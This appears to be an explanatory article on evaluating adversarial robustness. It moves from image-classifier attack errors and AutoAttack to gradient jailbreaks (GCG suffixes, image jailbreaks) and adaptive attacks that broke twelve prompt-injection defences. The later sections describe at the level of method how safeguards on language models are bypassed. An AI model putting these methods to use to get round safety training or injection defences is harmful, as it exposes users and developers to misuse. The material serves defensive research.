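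Randomised smoothing, the vote over noisy copies of an image, comes with a certificate in the ℓ2 norm. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of all possible noisy copies, more than half, get the winning label, the vote cannot change within a distance of

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The formula describes the worst case, a flat decision boundary. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the boundary can be no closer than 0.25 × 1.28, or 0.32. Since p has to be estimated from samples, the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. If all of 1,000 noisy copies agree, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and the certified distance is about 0.62.

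These distances are small by the standards of ℓ∞ benchmarks. An ℓ2 guarantee of 0.32 on a CIFAR-10 image covers ℓ∞ changes only up to about 1.5/255. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the best uncertified defences often had an estimated robustness orders of magnitude better than anything that could be proved. They also noted that a certificate covers only the images someone has checked. Verification software can also be wrong, and *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a test suite that exposed bugs in three established programs. Most robustness claims therefore still rest on failed attacks.

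### Errors that raise the estimate

The simplest mistake is to stop the attack too early. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) re-ran several flawed evaluations on 100 test images each. One ensemble defence had 48% accuracy under ten steps of PGD and 0% under 100 steps. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate does not rise. For a perturbation limit of 8/255, they expect attacks with full access to the model to converge within 100 to 1,000 steps of size 1/255, though attacks on some defences have needed a million. Very few real attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so limited computing time is a weak reason to stop early.

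An attack with many steps can still fail if each step is too short. The original evaluation of one detection defence used PGD with the raw gradient instead of rescaling it to a fixed length. The gradients were tiny, so the image barely changed, and accuracy was still 77% after 50 steps. When Pintor and colleagues restored the rescaling and doubled the number of steps, accuracy fell to 1%.

Running an attack from a single starting point also makes robust accuracy look higher than it is. On the robust MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, using 20 starts instead of one lowered accuracy by two to three percentage points. Carlini and colleagues suggest at least ten starts. This error is usually smaller than the others, because extra starts repeat the same search with any faults in its loss or gradients.

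The choice of loss can matter far more. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked one CIFAR-10 model twice with nearly the same search. The model's accuracy was 89.48% when the attack maximised cross-entropy and 0.00% when it maximised a loss built from logits. On another network, almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient had rounded to zero, and dividing the logits by a constant made PGD work again.

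Some attacks produce an adversarial example but don't return it, so robust accuracy is overestimated. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last image of the run, even if only an earlier one had fooled the network. On k-winners-take-all, the network whose loss jumps after tiny changes to the input, the attack lost a successful example this way for 23% of the images. Keeping those examples would have lowered estimated robust accuracy from 67% to about 44% without changing the search.

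#### Counting by attack instead of by image

The last common error is to run several attacks but report accuracy only under the strongest one. Suppose that attack A fools the network on images 1 to 3 out of ten, and attack B fools it on images 4 to 6. Accuracy is 70% under either attack alone, but an attacker can choose a different method for each image. Only four images resist both attacks, so robust accuracy is at most 40%.

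If s(a, x) is 1 when the network still classifies image x correctly after attack a and 0 otherwise, the evaluator should report

mean over x of [ min over a of s(a, x) ]

and not

min over a of [ mean over x of s(a, x) ]

Carlini and colleagues add that counting by attack makes defences hard to compare, because A may beat B under one attack and lose to it under another, but they say the two formulas often give similar results in practice. Croce and Hein's measurements support this. In their main results for models without randomness, combining four attacks image by image never gave an accuracy more than 2.2 points below that under the best single attack. The error is easy to avoid, but it explains few of the large failures.

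### Why a checklist was not enough

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for avoiding such mistakes. They describe the warning signs of gradient masking and advise evaluators to report clean accuracy, plot accuracy against the perturbation budget, publish the trained model and try attacks of different kinds. Running both I-FGSM and PGD, for example, adds little because they differ mainly in their starting point. Carlini and colleagues also advise against testing only with the attack used in training, because a network may have learned to resist that attack alone.

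Another check is to remove every part of a defence that is meant to protect the network, keep its designers' other changes, and attack what remains. If the network still looks robust, those other changes are probably obstructing the attack. An evaluator who writes a new attack should also try it on a model known to be broken.

Carlini and colleagues warn against following their checklist for evaluating defences mindlessly, because a useless defence could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences don't satisfy them all. Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow the guidelines could get the evaluation wrong. They blamed the need to retune attacks for each defence.

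### Attacks without gradients

An evaluator who suspects that gradients are misleading can do without them. Uesato and colleagues used simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which estimates a slope from the network's outputs alone. It draws a random list v of +1s and −1s, one for each pixel value, and computes

g = v · [ f(x + cv) − f(x − cv) ] / 2c

where f is the margin by which the true class leads and c is a small distance. The attack averages g over many draws and moves the image in the direction that lowers f.

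Suppose f = 3a − b for two pixels a and b. With v = (1, 1), the fraction equals 2, so g = (2, 2). With v = (1, −1), it equals 4, so g = (4, −4). Their average is (3, −1), which is the true gradient. Each draw of v takes two runs of the network, regardless of the number of pixels, but in a real image the other pixels make each estimate very noisy.

Because SPSA compares points a finite distance apart, it can detect a trend across the flat steps that rounding creates. It also needs no derivative of the defence. Uesato and colleagues used it on three of these defences and gradient attacks on the other two:

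| Defence | Data and budget | Accuracy under the earlier type of attack | Stronger attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | SPSA | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | SPSA | 10% |
| HGD (trained denoiser) | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | PGD through the denoiser | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | Gradients over fresh random draws | 1% |
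| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | SPSA | 51% |

HGD's 75% came from transferred examples only. Its denoiser is an ordinary differentiable network, so nothing had prevented a direct attack.

Adversarial training is the only defence in the table against which SPSA, the gradient-free attack, did worse than PGD. SPSA fooled the network on 0.2% of images where PGD had failed. This suggests that the network's gradients were informative but doesn't prove it, since both attacks could have failed on the same vulnerable images.

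Gradient-free attacks can also miss adversarial examples. They take a lot of computation, and Uesato and colleagues suspected that a longer run would have found still more adversarial examples for PixelDefend. A defender can stop SPSA by returning only a label, because small changes to the input then leave the output the same. The Boundary Attack needs only labels. It starts from a misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original, but it uses many more queries. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that randomised models defeated most gradient-free attacks.

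### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to remove the choices that evaluators tend to get wrong. It runs four attacks with the same settings on every defence and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

#### Automatic step size

Auto-PGD (APGD) is PGD with a step size that adjusts automatically. It starts with a step size of 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole box of allowed perturbations, and adds a quarter of the previous move to three quarters of each new one. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss. It also halves the step size if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size was not halved at that check. After each halving, it returns to the best image found so far.

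APGD first explores the set of allowed perturbations, then refines the best candidate. With a fixed step size, the loss tended to level off after a few steps. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models. With cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. Most of the exceptions were models with masked gradients, where very large steps worked best.

#### A loss that ignores scale

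AutoAttack runs APGD once with cross-entropy and again with the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the logit of the true class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the true class has a logit of 5 and the others have 3 and 1, the loss is −2/4, or −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change it. With logits that large, the cross-entropy gradient can round to zero. The margin loss also avoids this problem, but it still scales with the logits. Croce and Hein found the margin loss up to 21 points worse than DLR on individual models and never more than 5 points better.

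AutoAttack uses a targeted version of DLR, which tries each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn. This covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but only nine of the 999 on ImageNet.

#### The nearest adversarial example

The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, much as DeepFool does, but it considers only one target class at a time. It succeeds if the perturbation it finds is within the budget. It also targets nine classes, because handling all 1,000 ImageNet classes at once would take too much memory.

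#### Square Attack

Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes randomly placed squares of pixels and keeps a change if it moves the network's scores towards a wrong classification. It makes up to 5,000 queries per image. It is usually the weakest of the four attacks on CIFAR-10, but it gave the lowest accuracy on most of the MNIST networks.

#### The test on more than 50 models

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. For 49 models without randomness, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but one case. The reduction was more than 10 points for 13 of them and more than 30 points for eight. In the exception, AutoAttack missed the published figure by 0.03 points, and the designers had needed PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps to obtain it. These results show why one attack would not have been enough:

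| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Adversarial training, MNIST | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% | 89.62% |
| A model by Zhang and Xu, CIFAR-10 | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% | 68.7% |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

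APGD with the DLR loss was the most reliable of the four attacks. Robust accuracy under it was never more than 12 points higher than under the best attack on the same model, whereas for each of the other three the gap was at least 59 points on some model. FAB did not fool the k-winners-take-all network on any image that the network had classified correctly.

Croce and Hein also tested nine randomised cases. In three of them, they averaged gradients over 20 draws and left out FAB, because its examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little noise makes them fail. In the other six, randomness had little influence, so they ran the attacks without averaging. Robust accuracy fell in all nine cases, and by more than 10 percentage points in seven of them.

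### Defences that a fixed suite cannot judge

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, and the results for the k-winners-take-all defence show why. AutoAttack reduced the defence's accuracy to 18.50%, but the attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed for it reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version to 0.16%. AutoAttack's four attacks are fixed, so it can overestimate robustness most when the result depends on something they do not model.

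Pintor and colleagues compared the original evaluations of seven defences with both forms of APGD and with attacks they had repaired by hand:

| Defence | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Diverse ensemble | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
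| Detector that checks stability | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

APGD cannot compute a gradient through JPEG compression, so Pintor and colleagues ran it on the network without compression and transferred the images. When they repaired the attack with BPDA, robust accuracy fell to 1%. The DLR loss, usually the most dependable, did much worse than cross-entropy against deep neural rejection, a defence that adds an extra class for suspicious inputs. The defence's class scores are often nearly equal, which makes the denominator of the DLR loss extremely small.

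These two forms of APGD are only part of AutoAttack, and Square Attack might have lowered some of the figures. But Square Attack would have to evade a detector it was not designed for, and random noise can make its comparisons unreliable. Defences that purify an image through a long loop or change at test time raise similar problems. An evaluator has to design an adaptive attack for each of these defences.

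Designers can also tune a defence to a public test, adjusting it until its AutoAttack score is high, even if it has become harder for attacks to search and no more robust. To limit this, Croce and colleagues accept adaptive evaluations from outsiders for the RobustBench leaderboard, especially where AutoAttack flags a possible overestimate. One such flag appears when Square Attack beats the gradient attacks, so a defence that stops all four of AutoAttack's attacks does not trigger it.

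A single score also covers only one norm and one budget. Talluri cites a benchmark of 16 models under nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths, in which accuracy under the worst attack was below random guessing. A claim about ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 can still be true, but it is less useful to someone facing a less restricted attacker.

### Testing the evaluation

An evaluator can look for signs that an attack is malfunctioning even when no better attack exists yet. Pintor and colleagues defined six indicators that a program can compute for each image:

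1. The gradient is zero or the software cannot compute it.
2. The loss varies by at least 10% on average among 100 random points within a distance of 0.001.
3. The attack passed through an adversarial example but returned an image that is not one.
4. The best loss was still improving noticeably in the last ten steps.
5. The result fools the surrogate on which the attacker computed it, but not the defence.
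6. An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails.

Each indicator suggests a repair: BPDA for the first, averaging over random points for the second, better code for the third, and more or larger steps for the fourth. The last two call for a new loss or surrogate, which is much harder to automate. None of the indicators fired for PGD on an undefended network (0% accuracy) or an adversarially trained one (48%), while all seven flawed evaluations triggered at least one.

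The indicators can remain active after an attack is repaired, which helps show when it still needs improvement. With the robust accuracy of k-winners-take-all at 9%, two indicators were still active for some images, correctly suggesting that a better attack would lower it further.

Pintor and colleagues then tested six recent defences, five of them from RobustBench, and called all six evaluations unreliable because the unlimited attack failed on some images. That conclusion seems too strong. They ran this check on only ten images per model, and for the five RobustBench models the attack failed on two to five of the ten. An unlimited attack can also get stuck far outside the 8/255 box, where the loss is weak evidence about the search inside it. The result is a good reason to try other attacks but does not show that the published accuracies are wrong.

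#### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test an attack on a problem with a known answer. Their method changes the network so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then checks whether the original attack finds one:

1. Take a test image and draw random points around it, some well inside the budget and some exactly at its edge.
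2. Run all the points through the defended network up to its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, so that it separates the inner points from those at the edge.
4. If the separation is perfect, run the original attack from the test image. If not, skip the image.

The test image belongs to the inner class, so every point at the edge is an adversarial example for the new classifier. The rest of the network stays the same, including any rounding or unstable layers that might obstruct the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues also rescale the new layer so that its logits have the usual size, because very large logits alone can make an attack fail.

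The test needs a baseline because a planted example may be easy to hit by chance. If 1% of the points within the budget fool the new classifier, 200 random guesses will include at least one of them 87% of the time, so a 200-step attack that succeeds 87% of the time does no better than random guessing. The method therefore also measures how often random sampling succeeds with about the same number of tries.

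Detectors need two versions of the test. In the first, the planted examples pass the detector, so the attack has to find an error that the detector misses. An attack that ignores the detector might still succeed if the detector rarely rejects anything. In the second, the attack has to find an example that the detector rejects. Only an attack that takes the detector into account should do well on both.

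The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed a test of whether their attacks were strong enough. Other researchers had already broken nine of these 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two with stronger attacks, which also passed the test. Researchers evaluating the multi-resolution ensemble later used the same idea to show that the attack originally used against it was too weak.

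Zimmermann and colleagues compare a defence to a theorem and its evaluation to a proof. A reader can reject a proof by pointing to a faulty line, without showing that the theorem is false. Likewise, they argue, a failed test is enough to set aside a robustness claim, even if nobody has yet found adversarial examples against the defence. The burden of proof then falls on the designers, who know the defence best. A failed test does not show that the defence is weak, however. Passing does not establish robustness either, because the real adversarial examples may be harder to find than the planted ones. Classifiers without an ordinary last layer, such as those based on generative models, may need a different test, or there may be no suitable test for them.

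### Cheaper attacks

Most of AutoAttack's computing time goes on attacking several target classes in turn. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, get almost the same result from one untargeted run. They use cross-entropy to choose the first move and DLR for the rest. Their best version, A+, adds a few early steps that push the image away from its tenth most likely class, and stops doing so once that class no longer changes much from step to step. These are the results for one robust CIFAR-10 network at 8/255:

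| Attack | Accuracy left | Time |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 70.28% | 272 seconds |
| APGD with untargeted DLR | 68.23% | 276 seconds |
| Cross-entropy first, then DLR | 67.67% | 276 seconds |
| A+ | 67.44% | 275 seconds |
| Targeted APGD | 67.29% | 1,938 seconds |

A+ comes within 0.15 points of the targeted attack in a seventh of the time. Reversing the order of the losses gave 69.55%, so the order affects the result. On a RobustBench model with five restarts, the time saving was smaller, at a little over 40%.

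Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested A+ on networks whose gradients already worked well. They did not try it on defences such as k-winners-take-all, and the method does not address noisy or missing gradients. It seems best suited to repeated checks during the development of an adversarially trained network, with the full suite run at the end.

Talluri describes an even faster method, which scores how well a network's internal features separate the classes. It takes about a thirtieth as long as an attack, and in Talluri's tests it ranked models much as AutoAttack did. The score can help choose which models to test first, but it cannot give an upper bound on robust accuracy because it produces no adversarial examples.

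### Robust accuracy in 2026

In Croce and Hein's 2020 comparison, the best CIFAR-10 model had 89.69% clean accuracy and 59.53% robust accuracy at 8/255. The leader in the April 2026 copy of RobustBench had 73.71% robust accuracy on the same test, about 14 points higher. The strong models still rely on adversarial training, and much of the improvement has come from more training data. One of the large networks that Al-Najjar and Jelasity attacked was trained on extra images generated by a diffusion model and had about 70.7% robust accuracy.

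Robust accuracy is much lower on harder datasets. A network of the same type, trained the same way, had 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.67% robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes. On ImageNet, the adversarially trained network in the 2020 comparison had 63.4% clean accuracy and 27.6% robust accuracy at 4/255.

*VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust models with ordinary ones of similar design, a baseline that RobustBench largely lacks. It reports that the newest robust models come closer than early ones to the clean accuracy of ordinary models, but that a substantial gap remains, especially on CIFAR-100.

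## Gradient attacks on language models

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Attackers usually attempt either a jailbreak or a prompt injection. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to comply with a request that its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as an email or a web page. Neither attack has a perturbation budget, since the attacker may write anything. But the attacker can't take the small steps that PGD relies on, because tokens are discrete.

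### Ranking replacements

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced the best-known gradient attack on text, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It adds a suffix to a request and searches for tokens that minimise

L = −Σⱼ ln p(tⱼ | request, suffix, t₁ … tⱼ₋₁)

where the tⱼ are the tokens of an opening that agrees to the request. The attack assumes that a model which has started to comply will usually carry on.

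The network receives each token as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary and 0s everywhere else. The loss is a differentiable function of this vector, so backpropagation gives a gradient entry for every token in the vocabulary, including those not in the suffix. If the current token's entry is g_a and a replacement's is g_b, the linear approximation predicts that the swap will change the loss by g_b − g_a.

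Suppose the gradient entry for the current token is 0.2 and the entries for three possible replacements are −1.5, −1.1 and −0.4. The predicted changes in loss are then −1.7, −1.3 and −0.6. But swapping a token is a large jump, and the true changes might be +0.3, −0.8 and −0.1. In that case the gradient ranks the wrong replacement first, and the attacker can find this out only by running the model on each one. GCG therefore uses the gradient to make a shortlist, tests a random sample from it, keeps the swap with the lowest loss, and repeats.

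GCG is slow. In the original experiments, it tried 512 swaps at each of 500 steps, so producing one 20-token suffix took 256,000 runs of the model. By comparison, a PGD attack with 100 steps needs 100 gradients.

The search method also greatly affects an attack's success rate. Zou and colleagues tried to make Vicuna-7B, an open model, produce exact strings of harmful text. GCG succeeded on 88% of them, while AutoPrompt, an earlier method that tests swaps at only one position per step, succeeded on 25%. Two methods that optimise continuous stand-ins for the tokens succeeded on none.

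Even GCG misses attacks that exist. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta trained to refuse harmful requests, optimising a separate suffix for each request succeeded 56% of the time. A single suffix optimised on 25 requests worked on 84% of 100 new ones. The two tests used different requests from the same collection, so a working suffix probably existed for many of the requests on which the separate searches failed.

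### Do text attacks transfer?

Researchers expected them to. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), which used gradients to find token sequences that mislead a model on any input, noted that universal attacks often transfer, citing work on images. Zou and colleagues tested this by making suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open models, and sending them to commercial models with 388 harmful requests. These are the shares of requests with which each model complied:

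| Suffix | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Made on Vicuna (better of two) | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Made on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

In the last row, an attack counts as a success if at least one of four suffixes works, so the figures apply to an attacker who can make several attempts. The PaLM-2 figures favour the attacker even more, because the researchers sampled eight answers each time and counted a success if any one of them complied.

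Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's outputs, which Zou and colleagues suggest may explain the high success rates on the GPT models. If so, Vicuna worked like the surrogates that Papernot and colleagues deliberately trained on a target's answers. The suffixes also overfitted to the source models. Their success on other models rose during the first half of the optimisation, then declined while the loss on the source models flattened, much as extra I-FGSM steps reduced transfer between image networks.

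In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) repeated the experiment on 13 open models. They made three suffixes for each source combination that Zou and colleagues had used, and measured how much each suffix raised the share of answers that a separate classifier, Llama Guard, judged harmful. The average increase was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B. Developers had trained all three with preference optimisation, which adjusts a model towards answers that people or other models prefer. Some models without this training were vulnerable, but at least one, OpenChat-3.5, was not.

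Suffixes did not transfer reliably even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. Part of the problem was that the search produced some suffixes that failed on the models they were optimised on, and these could hardly test transfer. Suffixes optimised directly on the 13B version raised its share of harmful answers by only four percentage points on average. When Meade and colleagues optimised three suffixes on both versions together, two drew no harmful answers from either model.

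For the same reason, the paper's conclusion that preference-trained models are extremely hard to jailbreak goes too far. Its evidence comes from GCG, and Zou and colleagues had reported 84% success with GCG on one of these models, though with different requests and a different way of judging answers. Meade and colleagues are more careful about transfer, claiming only that GCG does not reliably find transferable suffixes for preference-trained models, not that none exist. They reproduced transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little to GPT-4.

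All the commercial models in the table date from 2023, and their providers have since replaced them. Providers can also block a published suffix without announcing it. The rates are evidence that text attacks can transfer between separately developed models, but they don't measure how often this would happen now.

### Images that jailbreak one model

Many language models also accept images, which, unlike text, give the attacker a continuous input. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) used gradient descent to find images that would make such models comply with harmful requests in general. In tests with more than 40 open models, the optimised image always jailbroke the model it was made on, usually within 500 steps, but had almost no effect on the others, even those that shared a vision component or language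 model with it.

Liu and colleagues found that attacking several ImageNet classifiers at once helped the attack transfer to other models, but this did not work for image jailbreaks. An image optimised on eight models jailbroke all eight and none outside the group. The optimisation also took about as many steps as it did for one model, which suggests that an image can be changed in so many ways that an attack can succeed on eight models with little need to exploit anything they share with a ninth.

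Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for cases where transfer was easier. They took models that started from identical weights and differed only in having some extra training data. An image made on one model raised the harmfulness score of the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was made on. Transfer also weakened as a single model continued training. After two further passes through the data, an image that had scored 87.5% scored about 40%, against 30% without an attack. An image made on eight close relatives of the target together brought the score near its maximum, except on one model, where it never worked. That model's developers had trained the connector between its vision and language parts before training the connector and the language model together.

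That exception fits the explanation of Gupta and colleagues, who proved for a simple case that attacks on internal representations need not transfer between models that behave identically. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead attributes poor transfer to the attack, arguing that the cross-entropy loss has a spiky surface, so the image overfits the surrogate. It reports much better transfer with a smoother loss and a restricted set of images. Attacks on classifiers that seek flat maxima use the same idea. The improved transfer does not contradict Schaeffer and colleagues, who claim only that their own serious efforts failed.

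Some newer models turn images into tokens too, which removes the advantage of a continuous input. Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, attacked one such family, Chameleon. Its tokeniser replaces each of 1,024 pieces of an image with the nearest entry in a fixed list, and gradients can't pass through this step. They trained a small network to imitate the step and computed gradients through that network instead, much as BPDA does.

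The best images succeeded on 71.3% of requests, compared with 63.8% for GCG, and took about a third of the computation. But these images were tested on a model altered to use the imitation tokeniser. With the real tokeniser restored, the success rate of one version of the attack fell from 71.3% to 47.5% and the other from 70.0% to zero, so GCG succeeded more often on the model as released. Rando and colleagues also found that their images did not transfer to other models.

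Image attacks with narrower goals have transferred even to commercial models from 2025. Li and colleagues, for example, used one to make GPT-4.5 misdescribe a picture.

### Twelve defences and two general attacks

Developers have often tested language model defences against fixed sets of attack texts that worked on earlier models. Such a test measures only whether those texts transfer, so a low success rate is weak evidence of robustness. Other developers ran GCG without adapting it to the defence.

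Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-examined twelve of these defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. They used two main automated methods. In the search attack, a language model proposes changes to a set of candidate texts, and the best candidates go on to the next round. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model learns to write better candidates by being rewarded for those that score well.

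| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text to be trusted | Search | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on known attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
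| StruQ | Trains the model on known attacks | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on known attacks | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector screens the text | Search | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate detector screens the text | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from a secret task | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
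| MELON | Compares the model's actions with those in a second, dummy run | Search | 76% |

The rates come from different benchmarks, so they cannot be used to rank the defences. The attack success rate against MELON rose to 95% when the attacker knew how the defence worked. Against Meta-SecAlign, a fixed set of attacks had succeeded 2% of the time, while the search reached 96% on the same benchmark. The Model Armor test also measured a commercial system from 2025, since the model behind the detector was Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attack optimised its text using feedback from the detector, so the result applies to direct attacks, not transferred ones.

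Two general methods were enough for all twelve defences, whereas Tramèr and colleagues had needed a different attack for nearly every image defence they studied. This is probably partly because neither method uses the target's gradients, so masking them doesn't protect a defence. Both methods also use scores from the defended system, which for detectors included the detector's confidence. A language model writes the candidates and can change its approach when one kind of text fails, which is part of how a human expert designs an adaptive attack. People still had to choose the method and the score for each defence.

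Gradient attacks carried over less well to language models. Nasr and colleagues report one strong result, 96% against RPO, but call current gradient methods for text unreliable and generally recommend the other attack methods. Data Sentinel detected almost every GCG attack in its designers' tests, but the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against it every time. In the Chameleon experiments of Rando and colleagues, GCG succeeded on 10% of requests against Circuit Breakers, far below the 100% in the table, although the two results are for different models.

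More than 500 participants in an online competition attacked a selection of the defences and collectively succeeded in every scenario, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the human attackers, because a scenario counted as broken if any one of them succeeded. It still shows that the automated attacks missed weaknesses, so even their high success rates are lower bounds on the defences' vulnerability.

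### An optimiser that carried over

Gradient methods can transfer between language models when the difficulty lies in the search itself. The clearest example is *Claudini*, in which AI agents wrote and tested new optimisation algorithms. The agents developed these on three open models of about seven billion parameters (Qwen, Llama 2 and Gemma), where the task was to make each model output a random sequence of tokens. The researchers then ran the algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a much larger model trained to ignore injected instructions. There, the attack had to make the model print one fixed word instead of following the user.

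The best algorithms succeeded on all 50 test instructions, while the best earlier method succeeded on 41 (82%), even after automatic tuning. The sample is small, but the earlier methods had a fair chance because the researchers tuned 25 of them, with 100 trials each, on one of the same three models.

Only the method transferred, because each algorithm computed new attack texts using Meta-SecAlign's own gradients. Several features of the experiment made this transfer likely. A random sequence has no meaning to exploit, so an algorithm can do well only by searching better. Changing the source model twice discouraged tricks that suited only one model. The final task also had the same form as the practice task, since both required a suffix that makes particular tokens probable.

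The defence matters as well. Meta-SecAlign's protection lies in its trained weights, with no rounding step or separate detector for the attack to get around. An earlier method had already reached 82%, so the gradients were clearly useful, and a better optimiser could improve the hard search that remained. Auto-PGD had a similar advantage over ordinary PGD on adversarially trained image classifiers. A better optimiser would have no such advantage against a defence that made the gradients useless or changed what counts as success. The agents also did not have to get a defence's untidy code running, which many agents in *AutoAdvExBench* had failed to do.

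The 100% is not comparable with the 96% that Nasr and colleagues measured on Meta-SecAlign, because their search did not need the model's weights and had to make an AI agent carry out harmful actions rather than print a word.

### Is the problem well enough defined?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that problems of attack and defence are harder to define, solve and evaluate for language models than for image classifiers, and that another decade of research may produce little progress.

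Jailbreaks illustrate all three difficulties. "Harmful" has no formal definition. There is also no natural limit on how much an attacker can change the prompt. Such a limit makes sense for images because replacing a cat with a dog should change the label, but a harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the prompt. Without a limit, even asking a model to repeat a harmful sentence could count as an attack. The search is difficult because tokens are discrete, and people still often find the best attacks.

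Evaluations usually use another language model as a judge. The judge may count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. A defence that filters answers the same way as the judge can also score almost perfectly without stopping the attacks that the judge misses. In the Chameleon study, Circuit Breakers often made the model produce gibberish, which the judges sometimes classified as a successful jailbreak, so the researchers had to exclude answers with many special characters.

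Rando and colleagues consider several replies, including that researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. Researchers could have kept an artificial limit, such as a suffix of fixed length, but chose not to. That shift explains why the problem got harder, but it doesn't help anyone measure progress on it.

Another reply is that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than classifying images, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context. Rando and colleagues answer that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. A third reply is that layers of safeguards may make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues accept that such systems protect users, but object that complexity and secrecy prevent outsiders from testing them properly. The work of Nasr and colleagues supports both sides. Their attacks got past combined detectors,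 but they still recommend detectors for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

The last reply is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues agree that this may be true of typical attacks, but they see barely any improvement against the strongest ones. Meta-SecAlign's results under fixed attacks and under an adaptive search show how much robustness to typical attacks can differ from robustness to stronger ones.

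Rando and colleagues' argument about definitions is stronger for jailbreaks than for prompt injections. The success of an injection can often be checked without a judge, for example by seeing whether an AI agent sent an email it should not have sent or whether a model printed a particular word. They acknowledge that the goal of an injection is often clear, and they recommend studying narrow problems with formal definitions. Forcing a model to output random tokens is such a problem, and better algorithms for it also worked against a trained defence. So far, though, this progress has been in attacking models, and it gives no reason to revise their pessimism about defences.
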